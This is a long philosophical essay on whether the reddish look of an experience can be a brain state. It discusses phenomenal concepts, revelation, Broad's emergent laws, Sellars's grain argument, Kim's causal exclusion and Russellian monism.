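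Smart specified that by "lightning" he meant the flash everyone can observe, not the way it looks. The comparison works because we can separate the look of lightning from the lightning itself and count the look as something in the observer. We can't do this with an experience, because the look is what we are trying to explain.

Papineau thinks that Kripke misdescribed the intuition. Someone who believes that Cicero and Tully were two men can easily imagine one without the other. She thinks that the identity is false, not that one man might have been two. According to Papineau, the claim that pain is a brain state seems false to us in the same way. We can easily imagine the brain state without the pain because we can't help thinking that they are different. If so, the identity theorist needs to explain why a true identity goes on seeming false, even to people like Papineau who accept it. He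 doesn't need to find some other possibility that we have confused with pain's absence, as Kripke did with heat. The persistence of the intuition is still a lot to explain, since a person who learns that Cicero was Tully soon stops feeling that they were two men.

### Thinking about an experience by having it

In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, a scientist called Mary learns every physical fact about colour vision while living in a black-and-white room. When she comes out and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Dualists say she has learned a new fact. Many physical monists say she has acquired a *phenomenal concept*, a way of thinking about an experience in terms of what it is like to have it. On their view, she could already think about the same experience as a brain state, and now she can think about it in a second way.

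Papineau explains how this might work with the example of a bird in the garden. When you look at the bird, your brain stores a sensory pattern, which becomes active again if you later see or picture the bird. You can use this pattern to think about that particular bird, its species, or your experience of seeing it. Which one you are thinking about depends on the sort of information you are ready to carry forward. You are thinking about the particular bird if you carry forward facts like its missing claw, about the species if you carry forward facts like its diet of seeds, and about the experience if you expect it to vanish when you shut your eyes and go fuzzy when you are tired.

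This gives Papineau an answer to Black. The woman at the wall has the experience, and her brain uses it to keep track of experiences of that type, which a physical system could do. She doesn't identify her experience through some further mental property.

Papineau's account also explains why the identity seems false. When someone thinks "*this* experience is brain process X", the first half of the thought involves the experience itself, or an imagined version of it, but the second half doesn't. The thought about neurons therefore seems to leave out the reddish look, and the thinker concludes that it must be about something else. But a thought can be about a thing without containing it, just as people can think about measles without having measles. Papineau calls the mistake the antipathetic fallacy, in contrast to the pathetic fallacy of attributing feelings to things that have none.

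Sundström (2007), in *Is the Mystery an Illusion?*, found cases in which this explanation predicts the wrong result. He looked at the off-white background of his document and considered whether his experience of it was the same as his brother's most salient experience at that moment. Only the first half of this thought involved an experience of off-white, so the explanation predicts that the two experiences would seem bound to be different. Sundström doubted that they were the same, since he had no idea what his brother was doing, but he didn't feel that they had to be different. Papineau also allows that Mary can later think about her experience of red without picturing it. If she compares this thought with one in which she does picture red, it may be obvious to her that both are about the same experience.

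So the contrast between vivid and pallid thoughts is not enough. Papineau could add that "my brother's most salient experience" doesn't specify what sort of thing the experience is, so it could be an experience of off-white, whereas a full description of neurons firing seems to rule that out. This would deal with Sundström's example, but it assumes, as some opponents of physical monism do, that we already know enough about the experience of off-white to see that it doesn't fit the neural description.

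### Does an experience show us what it is?

In *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism*, Goff defends revelation, the claim that a normal person can come to know the real nature of a quality of her experience by attending to it. Knowing the real nature of a property means understanding what it is for something to have it. Suppose a friend's favourite property is being a sphere. You can refer to it as "his favourite property" without knowing what it is. You know what it is once you think of it as having a surface on which every point is the same distance from the centre. Goff thinks that attending to a pain gives us this kind of understanding, though it does not tell us everything about pain, such as how many people are suffering from it today.

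His argument against physical monism is short:

1. By attending to a quality of our experience we can know its real nature.
2. If that nature were physical, we could find a physical nature by attending to it.
3. We can't.
4. So the quality is not physical.

Goff supports the first premise partly by appealing to how things seem and partly by citing two facts that he thinks it explains. The first is that a man in agony can be certain that he feels like *that*, whereas he can't be as certain that there is a laptop in front of him. The second is that we can know without research that an experience of red is more like one of orange than one of green. A physical monist could explain the certainty by saying that the man's concept of agony contains the agony, so he can't apply it wrongly. But such a concept carries no information about what the feeling resembles. The concept of an orange experience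 might instead describe it as a blend of a reddish element and a yellowish one, which would explain the resemblance to red. But then some mechanism in the brain has to detect that the description fits, and that mechanism can go wrong. Goff concludes that physical monists can explain either fact but not both.

The two facts may not be as firm as Goff needs. People make mistakes about how things look to them, as he accepts, and he doesn't say exactly how to recognise the cases in which they can't be mistaken. A brain that compared its own colour states could also register that two of them were similar without registering what either was made of.

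A physical monist can reject revelation. Papineau does, since he thinks that our simplest concepts are connected to the world by causes and history, and that we learn nothing from them about the natures of the things they refer to. This means that the woman at the wall learns nothing about what her experience is by having it. Botin (2023), in *Russellian Physicalists get our phenomenal concepts wrong*, thinks that no one who takes experience seriously should accept this. If we learned nothing about what pain is by attending to it, we would have no reason to be puzzled when a scientist said that it was the firing of C-fibres.

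Botin sets out the options in Goff's terms. A concept is transparent if it reveals the whole nature of the thing, translucent if it reveals part of it, and opaque if it reveals none. Goff had argued that identity theorists are stuck with opaque concepts. Every part of the nature of a wholly physical state is physical, so even a translucent concept would reveal something physical, and we find nothing recognisably physical when we attend to a pain. Botin answers that a concept can reveal a physical property without revealing it *as* physical. What the woman grasps really is part of the nature of her brain state, but she grasps it only as a way of feeling. (He uses the revelation challenge chiefly against physicalist versions of Russellian monism, and thinks that the ordinary identity theory survives it.)

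This works only if a person can understand what a property is in one way without knowing that a completely different description also fits it. Goff considers a strong version of this, which he calls dual revelation, on which introspection and neuroscience could each reveal the whole nature of pain, even though we couldn't reason from one to the other. He finds this hard to make sense of, since nobody who understands what a sphere is could be surprised by a second, unrelated account of what it is. He also thinks it would make it too easy to believe in almost anything. Someone who wanted to believe in a kindly woodland spirit could say that the spirit is the bark of the trees, and that botany and folklore are two ways of understanding its nature.

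The comparison with the woodland spirit is weak in one respect. We have no good evidence that such a spirit exists, but we already know that experiences do, and the causal argument gives us a reason to identify them with something in the brain. So an identity theorist can accept this surprising identity without accepting every other one. Goff's other point is harder to answer. If both descriptions give the whole nature of pain, even a being who understood both perfectly would be surprised that it could not create what one describes without creating what the other describes.

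### What does the identity leave unexplained?

If the identity theory is true, the woman's report does not contradict what a surgeon finds, because her experience is one of the neural events the surgeon could in principle record. The experience can also cause her to say "reddish" without being a separate cause from the brain state.

The theory also gets rid of the dualist's extra laws only if it identifies the properties of experiences, and not just the events, with neural ones. Malcolm cites J. T. Stevenson's reply to Smart that if sensations are brain processes, then brain processes have all the properties that made sensations danglers. This objection works against someone who identifies only the events, because the reddish feel is then a further property that a law must connect with the neural ones. It fails if the reddish feel is itself a neural property, since no law has to connect a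 property with itself, but a theorist who takes this view needs an answer to Black's objection.

We can still ask why this brain state is an experience of something reddish, rather than of something greenish or of nothing at all. Yetter-Chappell, in *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, draws a contrast with water, as Porter could with ice. The facts about molecules explain what water is like, but the facts about neurons don't seem to explain a reddish look. Papineau, as Sundström reports, replies that "Tully is Cicero" doesn't explain anything either, yet we accept it. He is right that an identity has no cause, so in one sense there is nothing to explain. But a complete physical account of the brain is supposed to include what her experience is like, whereas knowing that Tully is Cicero was never supposed to tell us what Cicero was like.

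Yetter-Chappell thinks the gap results from how our minds happen to work. She imagines a computer with two kinds of files. One kind contains a full description of each basic state the computer can be in, and the other contains an actual instance of a state. With the right wiring, the computer could match the instance to its description. A conscious being built the same way could have an experience of red and know immediately, without any experiment, which brain state it was. She argues that if physical monism is true, this would be genuine knowledge, and we lack it only because our brains aren't wired that way.

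This is an attractive explanation of why the identity seems arbitrary to us, but it assumes physical monism. If dualism were true and the experience merely accompanied the brain state, the same wiring would produce the same confident judgement, and the judgement would be false. The imagined being would also share one of our limitations. Even after reading a complete description of a brain state she had never been in, she would have to be in that state to find out what it was like.

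## Can red arise from parts that are not red?

Identity theorists say that the reddish look of the patch is a neural property, but they can't show why colourless cells should together have that property. Emergentists instead treat red as a property of a whole brain process and of none of its parts. Almost everything has properties that its parts lack, but it is much less clear that red could be such a property.

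### Three stones and a triangle

A boy puts a stone on a lawn, a second stone 3 metres north of the first, and a third 4 metres east of the first. The second and third stones are 5 metres apart, because 3² + 4² = 5², and the three stones mark the corners of a right-angled triangle. No stone is triangular, but anyone who knew where each stone was could work out the shape, even if she had never seen a triangle. This is weak emergence, in which a property of the whole follows from the properties and relations of the parts.

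Temperature works in much the same way, with more arithmetic. A single atom has no temperature, but in a gas of separate atoms, such as helium,

average of ½mv² = (3/2)kT

Here m is the mass of an atom, v is its speed, and T is the temperature measured from absolute zero. The constant k only converts degrees into units of energy. At 57°C, helium atoms typically move at about 1,430 metres per second. When hot helium mixes with cold, the atoms collide and share their energy, so the temperatures even out. Once we understand the collisions, we have explained everything that a thermometer measures.

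It is hard to see how anyone could do the same for red. The description of the stones already includes distances, and whether they form a triangle depends only on distances and angles. A description of the brain includes voltages, chemical concentrations, connections and rates of firing. We can combine these into averages, rhythms and waves, but no combination of them looks like a colour. In *Realistic Monism*, the philosopher Galen Strawson (2009) makes a similar point about liquids. Water is liquid although no water molecule is, and this is easy to understand because the molecules slide past one another instead of locking together. The whole explanation uses notions like size, mass and motion.

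Surface colour is one of the easy cases. Strawson mentions the philosopher Robert Van Gulick's example of ordinary emergence, a piece of purple cloth that contains no purple molecules. The molecules absorb some wavelengths more than others, and how the cloth reflects light follows from that. The red in experience is the difficult case.

### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

C. D. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, used a clock to illustrate what philosophers now call weak emergence. Someone who had never seen a clock could predict what it would do if they knew how its springs and wheels fitted together and had learned the laws of mechanics from other things. To explore how far such prediction could go, Broad imagined a mathematical archangel who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms.

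If a chemical compound's behavior follows from its parts, as a clock's does, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, that each molecule contains three hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom, and that the gas dissolves easily in water. He could also predict what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But he couldn't know that it would smell as it does, or that it would smell at all, unless someone told him or he sniffed it himself.

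Broad concluded that a separate law connects the structure with the smell. He called laws that link one level of organisation to the next "trans-ordinal", and those that link microscopic events to colours, smells and the like "trans-physical". A trans-physical law for red would state that whenever a certain kind of microscopic event happens in a region, that region is red or appears red to someone. Nobody could derive this law from any other. This is strong emergence, and it adds to the number of basic laws, since Broad thought each family of qualities would need at least one such law of its own.

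Broad had a further reason for thinking that these laws must be basic. We can describe a movement no one has ever seen by giving its direction and speed, but he thought no one could form the idea of sky-blue without having seen it, however many other colours she knew. This is probably too strong. David Hume thought that a person who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade, and Brouwer and Heeger's program reconstructed colours they had left out of the fitting. But Hume's person and the program both start from other colours, while the archangel has none to start from.

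Broad also classed temperature with colour, and thought that a special law was needed to connect moving molecules with a temperature of 57°C. This seems to conflate the temperature a thermometer measures, which follows from the motion of the molecules, with the feeling of warmth, which, like the smell of ammonia, does not seem to. Still, it is a little worrying for Broad's method that one of his own examples turned out to be partly reducible.

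Broad argues that denying that anything is really red would not avoid the special laws, because things would still *seem* red to people, and a complete account of the world would have to include those seemings and the laws that govern them. An illusionist will say that the archangel could predict the seemings too, because they are only dispositions to make certain judgements.

An identity theorist can instead reply that the archangel, like Mary in her black-and-white room, already knows about the brain process and lacks only a phenomenal concept of it, not a law. If this is right, the smell could be a property of the whole process, fixed entirely by the parts, even though no one could deduce it from a description of them. So the archangel's ignorance shows that the smell differs from the triangle, but not that it requires an extra law. To show that, Broad needs to establish that the smell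 and the brain process are different properties, which the example alone doesn't do.

### A pink ice cube

Wilfrid Sellars (1963), in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, used a pink ice cube to argue that colour cannot be weakly emergent. Philosophers call his reasoning the grain argument, because it contrasts the apparent smoothness of colour with the graininess of matter. With some help from his later lectures, it goes like this:

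1. According to physics, an ice cube is a system of particles, and none of them is pink.
2. If a thing is strictly a system of other things, each of its properties must consist in its parts having certain qualities and standing in certain relations.
3. Pink does not consist in any qualities and relations of colourless particles. The cube appears to be pink through and through, and every region of it, however small, appears to be pink.
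4. So the ice cube of physics is not pink, and the pink must be in the person who sees it.
5. But according to physics, that person is also a system of colourless particles.
6. So the pink isn't in her either, and we can no longer understand how anything could even *appear* pink.

Sellars thought that solving this problem required expanding science's list of basic entities to include something truly coloured, or something close enough to colour to play the same role.

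Sellars explained the second step with a ladder. No piece of wood in a ladder is itself a ladder, but for the whole to be a ladder is just for the pieces to have certain shapes and sizes and to fit together in a certain way. According to the principle, every property of a system likewise consists in its parts having certain properties and being related in certain ways. This means, in effect, that all emergence is weak, so Broad would reject the principle. Sellars admitted that it needed a defence and that he wasn't giving one. Physical monists can hardly object to it, though, because if the parts and their arrangement did not determine what the whole was like, physics would not have described everything. They must therefore find the mistake somewhere else in the argument.

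They can deny part of the third step, because the cube's *surface* colour does consist in how its particles affect light. But Sellars can grant this and restart the argument with the pink in the person's experience, which she may have when there is no ice cube in front of her.

The boldest reply is that there is no such pink. Landy (2019), in *Sellars's Argument for an Ontology of Absolute Processes*, explains why Sellars thought this impossible. A woman believes there is a pink ice cube in the freezer because her husband told her so. If she opens the door and seems to see it, she may be thinking exactly the same thing, but something has changed. Sellars said that the pink is now "somehow" present, and he thought that anyone who denied the existence of pink would have to deny this change.

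Daniel Dennett accepted the difference but thought it lay in what caused the two states. This proposal has trouble with the patient who saw bluish purple under electrical stimulation, because nothing purple caused the experience. Dennett could answer that the visual system was still part of the cause. But then it seems simpler to look for the difference in what the visual system is doing now, and a physical monist can do that. Sellars needs to show that nothing a system of particles could do would account for the difference, and his argument for this relied on smoothness.

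### Does pink have to be smooth?

The philosopher C. A. Hooker, whom Landy quotes, said that when he examined his own idea of colour, he found no idea of a simple, smooth quality. He suspected that people confuse the true claim that we do not experience pink as having hidden parts with the claim that we experience it as having none, which doesn't follow.

In a newspaper photograph, a grey sky looks even at arm's length, although it consists of black dots on white paper. The reader doesn't see the dots, but that is different from seeing that there are none. The same applies to the after-image. On a wall two metres away, a person with normal eyesight can just separate details about 0.6 millimetres apart. She has no evidence about whether regions much smaller than that are reddish, so Sellars goes beyond anything she could have noticed when he says "however small". Even Broad, who firmly believed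 in irreducible colours, was willing to suppose that a colour needs a certain minimum area.

James McGilvray made a related point about grammar. A freshly painted bench need not be a fresh bench, because "freshly" describes the painting, not the bench. Likewise, something could be smoothly red without being both smooth and red. A smooth appearance need not be smooth itself or be the appearance of something smooth.

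David Rosenthal found a better argument for smoothness in Sellars's work, though he did not accept the conclusion. To pick out part of a pink expanse, a person has to see or imagine a boundary around it, and a visible boundary requires a contrast between colours. So any part she can pick out must have a colour, and so must any smaller part she can pick out within it. This explains why colour always seems smooth to us. But Rosenthal pointed out that the argument applies only to parts we can pick out. A brain state made of many separate events could still represent a colour as smooth.

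Landy defends Sellars by extending the argument. He suggests that we cannot represent any object, however small, without representing it as filled by some quality, and that it makes no sense to talk about what objects are like apart from every possible way of representing them. If so, we can't understand the suggestion that a sensation only seems smooth. Landy admits that his defence then depends on some very ambitious claims borrowed from Immanuel Kant, and that some readers will find them harder to believe than the smoothness of pink. Their doubt is reasonable, because physicists do seem to understand the suggestion that a gas consists of separate atoms in empty space, whatever they have to imagine when they picture it.

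Green (1979), in *The Grain Objection*, rejected three versions of the argument. He found one plausible only if we do not perceive things directly. If the woman directly perceives the ice cube, the smooth pink thing she is aware of is the cube, and nothing in her brain has to be smooth. Another version is that a physical description of the world doesn't convey what pink is like. Green replied that we shouldn't expect it to convey everything that matters to human beings. The last version, which he connected with the philosopher Grover Maxwell, is that the experience and the brain have different structures. Green's main objection was that no one had said what "structure" means except from the point of view of someone perceiving it. Without a definition that doesn't depend on a perceiver, we can't compare the structure of the pink with the structure of the cells.

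Even so, Green concluded that the real difficulty for materialists is that sentience exists at all, which seems to require some kind of emergence. Rubenstein (2000), in *Sellars without homogeneity*, also gave up on smoothness but kept Sellars's conclusion that the present inventory of science is too small.

This seems the right way to read the argument. Suppose the reddish patch looked grainy, with thousands of separate pink dots. Nobody would feel that the problem had gone away, since each dot would still be pink. Sellars himself allowed for an ice cube of several colours, and said the important point was that every part of it had some colour. Smoothness makes the contrast between pink and particles more striking, but the problem, if there is one, is that no arrangement of colourless things seems to amount to a colour, whether smooth or speckled. Rejecting smoothness therefore removes Sellars's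 stated reason for the third step, but physical monists still face the difficulty that Broad raised with the smell of ammonia.

### Is a basic law a kind of magic?

If red does not follow from the parts, perhaps Broad was right that a basic law produces it. Strawson thinks this explains nothing. He argues that if one thing really emerges from another, it must do so because of something about the other thing. Liquids meet this condition, and so does a cricket team made up of eleven people. But if the parts of the brain are wholly without experience, he can find nothing about them that experience could emerge from, and it would be a miracle every time it did.

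Strawson compares getting experience from what has none to getting something extended from mathematical points, which have no extension, just by putting them in certain relations. He finds both ideas absurd in the same way. He knows that some physicists treat the basic particles as points, but he tells his readers not to be cowed by them, so the comparison will persuade only people who share his intuition about points. He accepts that if extension did turn out to emerge in that way, he would decide that he had picked the wrong comparison.

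Strawson is better on the comparison with life, which also once seemed to need a special explanation. He replies that if a machine copied a child atom by atom, biologists could use physics and chemistry to explain how the copy breathed, grew and digested food, but not to explain its experience. So biologists solved the problem of life only after setting experience aside.

A defender of basic laws can reply with Broad's observation that even ordinary predictions rest on laws that do not follow from facts about the separate parts. If one force acting alone would make a ball move north at 3 miles an hour, and another would make it move east at 4, the two together make it move roughly north-east at 5. Physicists learned this rule by experiment, and no one could have deduced it from the law for each force alone. If a law that combines forces can be basic, it is not obvious why a law that connects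 neural activity with red could not be. Broad saw nothing mysterious or unscientific in such a law, which could guide experiments and support predictions like any other.

Strawson also objects that if emergence can be brute, nothing is ruled out, and for all we know lead might turn into gold. But a particular law rules out a great deal. If a certain pattern of activity always produces red, it never produces green. An event that follows a basic law also isn't a miracle in the usual sense, because a miracle breaks a law. Strawson himself is prepared to accept that the smallest things have their basic properties for no reason.

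The disagreement is partly about what laws are. If a law is only a regularity in what happens, it need not involve only particles. Strawson thinks that this view of laws comes from misreading Hume, and that something in a cause's own nature must make it produce its effect. Broad could try to meet this demand, since he allowed that we might speak of "latent" properties, which chlorine always has but shows only in the presence of silver. The matter in a brain might likewise have a latent power to produce red. Strawson would ask what this latent property is like in itself. If it has nothing to do with experience, he thinks, it does not explain how red arises. If it is already a simple kind of experience, red does not come from wholly unconscious parts, which is what Strawson is arguing.

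Strawson shows that basic laws don't *explain* red in the way that collisions explain temperature, but the dilemma doesn't show that such laws are incoherent. A law for red would be very odd compared with the other basic laws. The rule for adding forces applies to every pair of forces anywhere, whereas a law for red would apply only to an enormously complicated arrangement of cells that, as far as anyone knows, did not exist for most of the history of the universe. Nature could contain such a law, but physicists have not found any others like it.

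The law also has to put the red in the right place. Under the laws Broad imagined, a quality pervades the region where the microscopic events happen. In the brain, that would produce two lens-shaped red areas at the back of the head, not a round one on the wall. A better law would produce an *experience* of something red and round. Its proponent must then explain how an experience can be of something round. Representationalists have to explain the same thing, but they posit no new laws.

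### Useful ways of talking

The physicist Sean Carroll thinks that physics needs no such laws. Clark (2021), in *Consciousness, Emergence, and the Limits of Poetic Naturalism*, quotes and criticises his account. Carroll starts from what he calls the Core Theory, which combines the standard model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for cases where gravity is weak. He says that this theory is "causally comprehensive", meaning that one equation predicts how any system, including a brain, will develop outside extreme conditions such as those in black holes and particle accelerators.

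People can also describe the same system more coarsely, for example by saying that a person is experiencing red. According to Carroll, the two descriptions are compatible because there is a definite map between them. Many states of the particles correspond to one coarse state, such as "experiencing the redness of red". The coarse description captures something real because it helps us predict what the person will do, but it adds nothing to the list of what exists. Carroll compares the two descriptions to different vocabularies for a single physical situation, and he admits that nobody yet knows what the map is.

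Clark's example of emergence is his non-stick frying pan. Its atoms are not individually non-stick, but he is happy to believe that a chemist could explain how the chemical bonds produce the non-stick surface. He wants a similar explanation of red. He says Carroll instead gives him an account of emergent *concepts* and *descriptions*, when the question was about properties.

Carroll could answer that, on his view, "she is experiencing red" and a long statement about particles describe the same event, so there is no second property to account for. But this makes his position very close to identity theory, and he could then replace "emerges" with "is" without losing anything. Like the identity theorist, he would still have to explain why that description of particles should be a description of an experience of red.

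The map doesn't settle the matter either, because Broad's laws or a dualist's would also give us a map from brain states to experiences, with many brain states for each experience. We can work out the map for temperature from the physical side by averaging the energies of the atoms, but as far as anyone can tell at present, we would have to compile the map for red by asking people what they see. The finished list would be very useful, and Carroll, Broad and Descartes could all accept it.

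Clark's second complaint is that other people can inspect his pan but not his pain. He takes this as a sign that experience may not be straightforwardly physical, and suggests that it may be a matter of how the brain represents the world. This complaint seems weaker than the first, because a property can be physical even if most people can't recognise it when they look at it. Clark concludes only that we shouldn't assume that experience is physical before anyone has explained it. But Carroll has a reason for thinking it is physical. If the Core Theory already predicts that the person at the wall will say "reddish", adding an extra property would explain nothing more.

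### What would the red do?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this thought into the causal exclusion problem. It uses much the same premises as the causal argument for monism and shows what they imply for red that emerges by a basic law. Suppose brain state P gives rise to the red in a person's experience. A minute later she remembers the patch vividly, and we would like to say that the red helped cause her memory.

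1. The memory is an experience too, so it arises from a brain state of its own, P*.
2. Once P* occurs, the memory occurs, whatever happened earlier. So the red could cause the memory only by causing P*.
3. P* is a physical event, so it has a sufficient physical cause, which we can take to be P.
4. P* does not have two separate sufficient causes.
5. So the red does not cause P*, and it does not cause the memory.

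The same reasoning applies if we replace the memory with the remark "That's reddish." Kim argued that this reasoning still allows temperature to have effects, because temperature is just the motion of the molecules described as a whole. The heat of the water cooks an egg because the moving molecules cook it. A weakly emergent red would keep its effects for the same reason. A strongly emergent red is meant to be something more than the activity of the cells, so its defenders can't credit it with that activity's effects.

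They can try saying that the red makes a difference because without it there would have been no remark. This is true in one way, since without the red there would presumably have been no P either. But we want to know what would have happened if P had occurred and the basic law had not held. It seems she would have made the same remark, with no red for it to be about.

The other option is to deny that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. The red would then move ions that would otherwise have stayed where they were, and Carroll's equation would give wrong predictions for some brains. Broad thought that chemical compounds, such as common salt, might behave in ways that did not follow from any general law about their elements. In 1927, two years after his book came out, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bond, and chemists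 have been extending the explanation ever since. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin has argued that such discoveries, and not any mistake in the reasoning, ended Broad's school of emergentists. Someone who now says that red moves ions has to claim that brains are an exception, even though physics has explained all the cases that seemed more promising for emergence.

Sellars had already seen a version of the problem. According to Landy, he complained that in both dualism and emergent materialism, physical states follow one another by their own laws, while each colour is attached to a physical state and has no effects. He wanted colours to play a causal role, so he suggested that the world basically consists of processes that are not changes in any object, like the one we report when we say "It is raining", where "it" doesn't name a thing that rains. Some of these processes would make up what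 we call particles. Others would occur only in creatures that sense, and the two kinds would affect each other. Sellars offered no laws for this and left future scientists to find them. If they did, current physics would be wrong about what goes on in brains, so his proposal is open to the same doubts as the hypothesis about ions.

By 2005 Kim had conceded part of the case. He thought that we could account for beliefs and desires by what they do, but not for the qualities of experience, and that these qualities probably have no effects. He made an exception for the similarities and differences between them. A driver can obey traffic lights as long as red and green look different to her, regardless of how each one looks. The difference between red and green can therefore affect what she does, but that difference is a structural property. On this view, the red itself, which seemed to need a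 special law, still has no effects, and people who say that the patch is reddish do not say so because of the red.

### One substance, new properties

Strong emergence would answer the argument from Leibniz's law. The brain process would have the red of experience, so the after-image's redness would be no reason to think the after-image was something other than the process. Broad said that someone who believes in emergent laws could still hold that there is only one fundamental kind of stuff. There would be no soul, and nothing in the person's head except the usual cells. In this sense strong emergence is a form of monism.

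This view is not physical monism, though, because physics would leave something out. An archangel who knew every physical fact and law would still have to learn the law for red separately because, on this view, it is an additional fact about the world, not because he had never seen red. Physicists could add the law to their science, as they once added electric charge, but the result would not be physics in Mørch's sense, which excludes any science that treats consciousness as fundamental.

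Sellars used "physical" in two senses. In the wide sense, a thing is physical if it belongs to the network of causes. In the narrow sense, it must also be of a kind that could exist in a world without sensing creatures. A strongly emergent red could be physical in the wide sense, but only if it caused something. It could never be physical in the narrow sense.

Strong emergence is therefore monism about things and dualism about properties. It differs from other forms of property dualism mainly in that the new property belongs to the whole process and appears only when the parts are arranged in the right way. The basic law linking that arrangement to the new property is one of Feigl's nomological danglers, and much of the reason for adopting physical monism was to get rid of such laws.

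## Could redness be what some brain matter is in itself?

Broad's laws would add red to a brain that otherwise lacks it. Some philosophers suspect that the red is already there, and that physicists and physiologists miss it because they discover only what matter does. If these philosophers are right, the premise that no brain state is red is false, at least when "red" means the red present in experience.

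### What the physiologist sees

Bertrand Russell opened up this possibility in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Physicists can tell us that an electron repels other electrons, follows a curved path near a magnet, and speeds up by a definite amount when given a particular push. These facts all concern how the electron affects other things and how they affect it, and if we ask about those other things, we get the same sort of answer. Russell concluded that physicists discover the structure of the world but not what the things in it are like in themselves.

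A physiologist looking at a patient's brain is in the same position. The greyish look belongs to his own experience, at the end of a chain of causes that began in her brain tissue, so it shows how her brain affects him, not what it is in itself. If the patient's experiences are events in her brain, they are part of what he is looking at, although he cannot recognise them.

The argument requires only that the physiologist sees the patient's brain by having an experience, and that the qualities of his experience need not be qualities of her brain. Russell went further and said that what the physiologist sees is in the physiologist. This sounds wrong, since the physiologist surely sees the patient's brain.

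So far this explains only why a surgeon's failure to find red proves nothing. Russell also made a positive claim. *The colored-brain thesis* (Pessoa, 2021) quotes him as writing that percepts, the experiences we have in perceiving, are "the only part of the physical world that we know otherwise than abstractly." This claim is harder to defend, because if nobody can tell from outside what brain tissue is in itself, it might be red, but it might equally be like nothing we have ever encountered. To conclude that it is red, we have to assume that the patient's experience shows her what that bit of her brain really is, which is the claim of revelation that Papineau rejects.

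Russell also had to weaken his claim about structure a little. Newman objected to this book that one can find relations with any structure among enough objects, so if physicists knew only structure, they would know little more than how many things there are. Russell replied that he had not meant to go so far, since he had always assumed that percepts and other events belong to one order in space and time. This correction allows physicists some knowledge beyond pure structure, but no knowledge of red.

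### The coloured brain

The most literal version of the idea is older than Russell's book. In 1888 the Oxford philosopher Thomas Case argued that people could infer a physical world from what they sense only if what they sense is physical too. He also thought science had shown that what they sense is inside them, so he concluded that it must be the nervous system. On this view, a man who sees white senses his own optic nerves coloured white. F. H. Bradley found it hard to believe that when he smelled a smell he was aware of "the stinking state" of his nervous system. Case was not a materialist, because he thought the white was physical but the act of sensing it was mental.

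Edwin Boring came close to the same view in 1933, when he wrote that "a perfect correlation is identity". Place took Boring's green and putrid brain events as a reductio ad absurdum, because he held that colour concepts do not properly apply to brain processes. This is a fair comment on the colour words we use for tomatoes, but people who believe in coloured brains are talking about the red and green of experience.

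Pessoa defends the thesis and thinks it sounds absurd only because people expect a surgeon to see green neurons in the brain of someone looking at an avocado. The avocado's skin has to reflect light in a certain way to look green, but the brain can have the green of experience without reflecting light that way.

On Pessoa's view, this green is a real physical or chemical quality that scientists have not yet recognised. He writes it as (Σω)q, where ω is the material of the brain, Σ is its organisation, and q is the quality that arises from the two together. Organisation alone is not enough. He guesses that the qualities involve electromagnetic interactions in regions about the size of a cell, or five thousandths of a millimetre. To conclude that Mary learns something non-physical when she leaves her black-and-white room and sees red, we have to assume that anything physical we can know, we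 can know through theories and measurements. Pessoa rejects this assumption, so he can say that the red Mary discovers was physical all along.

Pessoa does not give the qualities any causal powers beyond those that physiologists describe, so it is hard to see how an instrument could detect one, although we would expect chemists to find them eventually if they are chemical. He also accepts that nothing will explain why a certain arrangement of matter has a certain quality. Scientists will have to postulate it, as Einstein postulated that light has the same speed for every observer. But Einstein's postulate had consequences that physicists could measure, and Pessoa's postulates look much more like Broad's trans-physical laws. In this form, the coloured brain therefore explains red no better than strong emergence does, though the idea is not absurd.

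### A world made of pixels

Russellian monists hope to avoid such laws. In *Panpsychism and Russellian Monism*, Alter and Coleman (2018) define the view as the claim that consciousness consists at least partly of the intrinsic properties that underlie the dispositions physicists describe. Negative charge, for example, is a disposition to repel other negative charges. Russellian monists think that an intrinsic property of the electron must account for this disposition, and that the same property helps to make up experience.

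Pautz (2015), in *A Dilemma for Russellian Monists About Consciousness*, explains the view's appeal by imagining a world whose inhabitants are made of small yellow squares, or pixels. They can see large patterns but not single pixels. Their physicists work out that there must be pixels, that each has one of a few properties, X, Y and Z, and that these properties obey strict laws. They know nothing else about X, Y and Z.

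These people find their own bright yellow faces puzzling. Nothing they learn about where the pixels are and what laws they obey implies that anything is yellow. Some argue that yellow must be something extra, because they can easily conceive of the same structure without it. But suppose that X *is* yellow, a fact their physics leaves out. If they knew this, they would see at once that enough X pixels in the shape of a face make a yellow face.

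Russellian monists think that we are in the same position. This would explain both why red doesn't seem to follow from a description of neurons and why it is nothing extra. Philosophers call the hidden properties "quiddities". A mountain whose particles had different quiddities but the same structure would still be a mountain, whereas an experience would not be the same experience. So the woman who sees the reddish patch could have a copy who matched her in every measurable respect but experienced nothing. This is compatible with the view because the copy would have different quiddities and so would differ from her physically.

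The view also gives red a causal role. Kim's exclusion problem arises because the brain state seems to leave nothing for the red to cause. If the red, or whatever makes it up, underlies the electrical properties of the cells, the red and the brain state don't compete as causes, since the cells could not have those properties without something underlying them. The philosopher Robert Howell thinks a version of the problem remains. He argues that the hidden property may cause things, but not because of what it is like, since the woman's copy would also say "reddish".

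Alter and Coleman think that Russellian monists can answer Howell. They could say, for instance, that a brick holds up a shelf even if another brick would have done as well. That seems right, but if any brick of the right size would have done, we can't tell which brick is under the shelf just from the fact that it is up. In the same way, the woman's remark would not be evidence that her brain contains any red.

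### What are the hidden properties?

Panpsychists say that the hidden properties are experiences. On their view, even an electron has experience, though presumably very little, and the woman's experience of red consists of vast numbers of these simpler experiences. This view doesn't require anything in her brain to be red.

Panqualityists say that the hidden properties are qualities, which can exist without anybody experiencing them. The American philosopher Stephen Pepper held a version of this view in the 1960s. Feigl thought it was not unreasonable, provided that the qualities of ordinary matter were much more "colorless" than the ones we experience. This version takes the red most literally, because the brain could contain red in much the way that the pixel people's faces contain yellow.

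But a red that nobody experiences is not an experience of red. Durant Drake, who held a similar view in 1933, thought the brain's mechanism turns the red into an experience. He held that the brain consists of the same stuff as everything else, but is a very special mechanism that perceives, remembers and can report on itself. Chalmers objects that we can conceive of all the same qualities in the same arrangement with nobody aware of them. If he is right, panqualityists can say where the red is, but they need a separate theory of awareness just as much as representationalists do.

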